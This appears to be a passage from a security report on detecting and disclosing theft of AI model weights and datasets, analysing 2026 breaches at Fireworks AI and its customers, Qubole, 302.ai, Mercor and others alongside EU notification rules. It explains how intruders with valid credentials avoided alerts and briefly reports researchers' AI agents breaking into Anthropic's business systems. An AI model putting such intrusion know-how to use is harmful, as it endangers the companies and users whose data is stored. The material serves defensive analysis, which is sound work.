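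The company can then report in phases, beginning with approximate numbers and adding details later, and there is no penalty if the incident turns out not to be a breach. This suits a cloud theft because the first report can give the maximum set of data that may have been taken, and later reports can reduce it. According to UA.News, Fireworks' account to its customers instead grew over six days, from synthetic test data to possible customer records and then a confirmed list.

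In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that loses an unencrypted USB key has to report it, even if nobody can establish whether a stranger read the files, because the company is reasonably certain it has lost the availability of the data. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cloud bucket with a missing read log, because a thief who copies the bucket leaves the original in place.

A company without read logs would take a risk by arguing that it never became reasonably certain of a breach. The EDPB says that companies must have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and that regulators can penalise inadequate security separately from a failure to notify. The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. A company that stores data on behalf of customers must tell them about a breach without undue delay and leave them to assess the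 risk.

The European rules may become looser. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents member governments, agreed a position that would extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. This is not yet law, and the European Parliament still has to agree its own position (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). If the higher threshold becomes law, companies will probably decide more of the uncertain cases themselves, without a regulator seeing them.

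## What the incidents disclosed in 2026 show

The intruders who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 accessed both model weights and customers' datasets, which makes the break-ins a useful test of these methods. Three customers also described their own losses, so outsiders can follow how the known damage grew from some stored passwords and keys to whole collections of files.

### Two ways into Fireworks

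Fireworks runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig. On 6 October it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts. Environment variables are settings a program reads when it starts, and they often contain passwords and access keys. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and then published a bulletin. At that point it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or personal information, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

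The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran an unauthorised workload and accessed more customer data. Fireworks detected and stopped them the same day.

Nobody had approved the workload, so a comparison with the scheduler's records might have exposed it, but Fireworks has not said publicly how the intruders were detected.

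Same-day detection did not prevent the loss at Fireworks AI. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed person who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data. Assuming 50,000 files averaging 1 MB each, the total would be 50 GB, which takes 40 seconds to copy at 10 Gbit/s.

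On 9 November Fireworks updated its bulletin to say that its investigation of the first intrusion had found access to account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". So at least some of the models and datasets were lost in the intrusion for which Fireworks had earlier reported no evidence of access to either. The update came 31 days after that earlier finding, which Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still reporting on 7 November.

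Fireworks said it knew only about the stored secrets when it published the first bulletin. That is believable three days into an investigation, but a customer reading the bulletin in late October could not tell whether Fireworks had searched its storage records and found nothing, or had not yet searched them.

The phrase "incomplete models" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the intruders got only some of a model's files, in which case the copy probably won't run, or that they got every file of a model that was still in training. 杨 reads it the second way, as unfinished weights. A checkpoint saved halfway through training is as large as the final one and still runs, though it performs less well. Which of these the intruders took may be the most important question in the case for the customer who owned the model, but it isn't clear from the public accounts.

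### Who had the logs

The customers took very different lengths of time to learn what they had lost. Uber's dates below come from its notice to California's attorney general, as reported in CNA's *Uber says US drivers' license data stolen in data breach*. Notion's dates come from UA.News, and Cursor's come from the Russian business magazine Инк.

| Company | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
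| Fireworks, in public | 9 October: stored secrets only | 9 November: also billing information, datasets and incomplete models |
| Uber | 9 October: someone had used stolen credentials to access its Fireworks account | 13 October: personal information was among the data accessed |
| Notion | 2 November: apparently only synthetic test data | 6 November: possibly customers' data; 8 November: a confirmed list |
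| Cursor | 30 October: a notice to customers | 13 November: the attack began with a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks |

One likely reason for the difference is where the files were. Uber's security team oversaw the cloud storage that held its files, and Fireworks only had credentials for it, so Uber could search its own records as soon as it heard that the credentials were compromised. Notion had stored files at Fireworks, so it depended on Fireworks to find out what the intruders had read. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Fireworks may have discovered the two losses at different times. Still, a company that sends its data to a supplier should find out beforehand whether the supplier logs reads and how quickly it would hand over the log.

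In a filing with Iowa's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, Uber's lawyer wrote that the storage environment "had alerting enabled" but that no alerts went off. The intruder had valid credentials and used data flows made available by the compromise of a supplier's system. If the requests came through the supplier's own systems, an alert for a new principal or an unfamiliar network would not have fired, and a rule refusing requests from outside the supplier's network would not have blocked the requests.

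A byte budget might have worked better. The stolen data included images of driving licences, and Инк reports that nearly 150,000 drivers were affected. If each driver's images took up 1 MB, the total would be about 150 GB. Reading that much would stand out if the supplier normally read a few thousand new images a day, but not if its jobs regularly reread the whole collection. Uber could also have limited the loss by deleting each image from the shared storage once the supplier had processed it, if the work allowed that.

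Uber dated the attack to 7 October, the day after Fireworks identified the malicious activity. If both dates are right, the stolen credentials still worked after Fireworks detected the intrusion. An investigator who examined activity only up to the day of detection would have missed the theft of Uber's data.

The published number of affected drivers also grew, but for a different reason. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reported 7,870 people in three US states. ITPro later reported at least 16,236, before the figure of nearly 150,000 was published. US states publish breach notices separately, and some omit the number of residents affected, so the early totals mostly reflected which states had published. Uber may have known the full number much sooner.

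**Cursor**, which makes a code editor with AI features, kept a storage bucket for sharing data with Fireworks. An intruder obtained the access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy data from the bucket, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The key was read-only, so the intruder could copy the files but not alter or delete them.

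The bucket held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode and whose data could be used for training. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the sessions belonged to fewer than 0.05% of users. But some sessions contained working credentials, which the intruder used to enter other services that Cursor relied on. On 29 October the intruder used another stolen credential to put a tampered version of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users.

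Cursor's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and the company revoked the Fireworks key. By then the intruder had the credential for publishing extensions. The public accounts don't make clear whether the monitoring flagged the copying of the bucket or something the intruder did later with the contents. Only flagging the copying would be evidence that Cursor could detect bulk reads.

The case shows that the size of a training data theft is a poor guide to the harm. A few lines of text in an old session record were enough to reach another system. Companies can scan datasets for credentials before sharing them, and again after a theft to decide which keys to replace first. They can also remove old data from shared buckets. If Cursor had deleted the 2025 sessions once Fireworks had finished with them, the intruder could not have copied most of what was taken.

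**Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify its users' conversations with an AI assistant. The intruders obtained transcripts from this work, affecting less than 1% of workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no author's name or workspace identifier attached, which protects users but makes it harder for Notion to work out whom to warn. The text still contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords.

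Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted all its files there. That was a sensible precaution against further theft, but Notion didn't have a confirmed list of the compromised data until five days later. Unless Notion or Fireworks kept a copy, the deletion would have made it harder to determine whose data the stolen files contained. Before deleting its files, a company could save a copy and an inventory of them in storage that the supplier can't reach.

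杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence that inference traffic, prompts or outputs had leaked, because its services for running models don't keep this data by default. But the Notion transcripts contained users' questions and the AI's answers. Both accounts can be true if the transcripts were stored files that Notion had supplied for classification, not live traffic. A Notion user who read only Fireworks' statement could easily have concluded that their conversations were safe.

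### What Fireworks changed

Fireworks hired Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, and made changes relevant to all three approaches to detecting theft. According to 杨, it strengthened its logging and monitoring and preserved evidence for the investigation. It tightened access to its storage and analytics systems, restricted connections between its networks and removed privileges that accounts did not need. It also replaced the affected credentials and made it harder for an intruder to create new ones.

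In the most drastic change, Fireworks temporarily switched off the feature that let customers upload and download training datasets themselves. It also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. Switching off the feature blocks one way to steal data and makes theft easier to detect, because any bulk download through a customer's account is now suspicious. It also inconveniences customers who need their own data back, which probably explains why Fireworks called the measure temporary.

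The description of the logging changes is too vague to be useful to anyone else. Fireworks may have turned on read logs for the first time, kept existing logs for longer, or added alerts to them. Each change would imply a different weakness in October.

Several other facts are not public:

- which logs existed during either intrusion, and how far back they went
- whether the weights and datasets at Fireworks were in object storage or on the disks of the development machines
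- how many bytes the intruders took, and how many customers' models were affected
- whether the investigators proved that the intruders read each file or only that they could have

The case is limited evidence about cloud storage because the files may have been on the machines' own disks, in which case even a perfect log of bucket reads would not have recorded their theft. The evidence is better for Cursor, which named a storage bucket, and for Uber, which named a cloud storage environment.

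### Bulk copying through Qubole

A separate campaign in the same month was closer to a typical bulk theft. Qubole is a data-processing service whose customers give it access to their AWS accounts. Between 14 and 26 October, intruders used two compromised Qubole accounts to enter the AWS accounts of dozens of companies, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii prin conturi AWS*. One customer lost millions of files.

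The security company Wiz found much the same sequence in each victim's account. The intruders assumed a role that the customer had created for Qubole, listed the buckets and the objects in them, and downloaded the files. They took whatever the role could read, without selecting particular data.

AWS's management events would cover only the first two steps. A victim that had not turned on data events would be in the same position as tecRacer's client in 2021.

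Some of the roles were no longer in active use, but the customers had never withdrawn Qubole's permission to use them. A company can set an alert for any use of such a role, because there are no legitimate reads to confuse with the theft. Even the free management events would be enough to trigger the alert. Deleting unused roles is better than monitoring them, and a company can find them by listing every role that an outside supplier can take on and checking when each was last used.

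### Exposed at 302.ai, reportedly taken from Mercor

Two other incidents show that a number of terabytes means little unless the reader knows what it measures. 302.ai, which sells access to AI models, left 22.72 TB in an Azure store that was open to the public. The figure is precise because it measures what was in the store. No outside party could say whether anyone had copied the data, so the case remains an exposure, the first step on the scale of findings.

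A complete copy would take a little over two days at 1 Gbit/s and about five hours at 10 Gbit/s. A week-long exposure would therefore have left ample time to copy all the data, but that is not evidence that anyone did.

302.ai itself may have been able to learn more from Azure's default byte counts, even with read logging off. A total of 3 TB for the whole exposure, for example, would rule out a copy of all 22.72 TB but not the theft of a file the size of the example checkpoint, which is smaller than 3 TB. Azure deletes these figures after 93 days, so exporting them is one of the first things to do after discovering an open bucket.

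Intruders reportedly took about 4 TB from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. This is less than a fifth of the 302.ai figure, but the finding is more serious because it refers to data that left storage. The figure is also much less certain. Its reliability depends on who produced it and how, since a thief may exaggerate and a company may have counted everything the thief could reach. Investigators could check the claim against the number of bytes a bucket sent out. If all the stolen data came from one bucket that sent out only 1 TB during the intrusion, the true figure can't be 4 TB, unless the thief is counting the files' decompressed size.

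Mercor's customers face the same problem as Notion. If the intruders took a dataset only from Mercor's storage, an AI company could log every read of its own buckets and still have no record of the theft.

### How companies report finding nothing

Companies also publish what they believe the intruders did not take, and the wording varies more than it first appears to.

On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer later pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone accessed model weights. The value of that statement depends on what the company searched. An engineer may have valid credentials and ordinary reasons to read a checkpoint, so looking for refused requests or strange addresses isn't enough. A convincing search would also have to compare the engineer's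 reads with approved jobs over the whole period of employment. Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether OpenAI did this.

A different kind of incident involved Anthropic's business systems. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered those systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in October that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but not model weights, source code or conversations. Saying that the weights were not exposed is a stronger claim than saying that a search found no evidence of exposure. A company can support the stronger claim without a perfect read log if it can show that the business systems had no route to the weights and held no credentials for them.

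Outsiders can also check Anthropic's claim about model weights against the intruders' account. Cathedral, which carried out the intrusion, wanted publicity and described reaching salary records and internal messages. It had every reason to mention model weights if its agents had found any. Their absence from its account is decent evidence for Anthropic's claim, although it comes from the intruders and not from Anthropic's logs. Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was, which makes their apparent agreement on this point more believable.

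Other statements are narrower than they may seem. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but that covers changes to them, not copying. Fireworks said that as of 25 October it had detected no further successful access on "the Fireworks platform customers use". That leaves out the development machines, where the second intrusion took place. Uber said it had not identified any misuse of the drivers' data, but this should reassure drivers very little, because Uber has few ways of finding out whether a criminal in another country is using a copied licence.

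Cursor said that users of its Privacy Mode were unaffected because the copied bucket held only sessions from people who had the mode turned off. A dated inventory of the bucket would be enough to prove that it held no Privacy Mode sessions, regardless of what the read log contained.

Northflank, another hosting company attacked that month, took the opposite approach to Fireworks. After a warning from Wiz on 30 October, it told customers to assume that intruders had all their environment variables, before anyone had established which ones were taken, and to replace every credential. Some customers later reported unauthorised use of their AI keys.

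Infobae describes evidence from Wiz that supports this choice. In two cases Wiz traced, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of obtaining them, with a single request from a home internet address. Heavy use began four days later in one case and seven in the other. In the first, the thieves made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. A company that replaced its keys on the first day would have avoided nearly all of this, but one that waited six days for a confirmed list, as Notion did, might not have.

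A company can make a stolen credential useless by replacing it, so it makes sense to replace every credential that may have been stolen immediately and investigate afterwards. But it has no way to revoke a copied checkpoint. For weights and datasets, acting early can stop further copying and preserve the logs, but the company still has to find out what was already taken.
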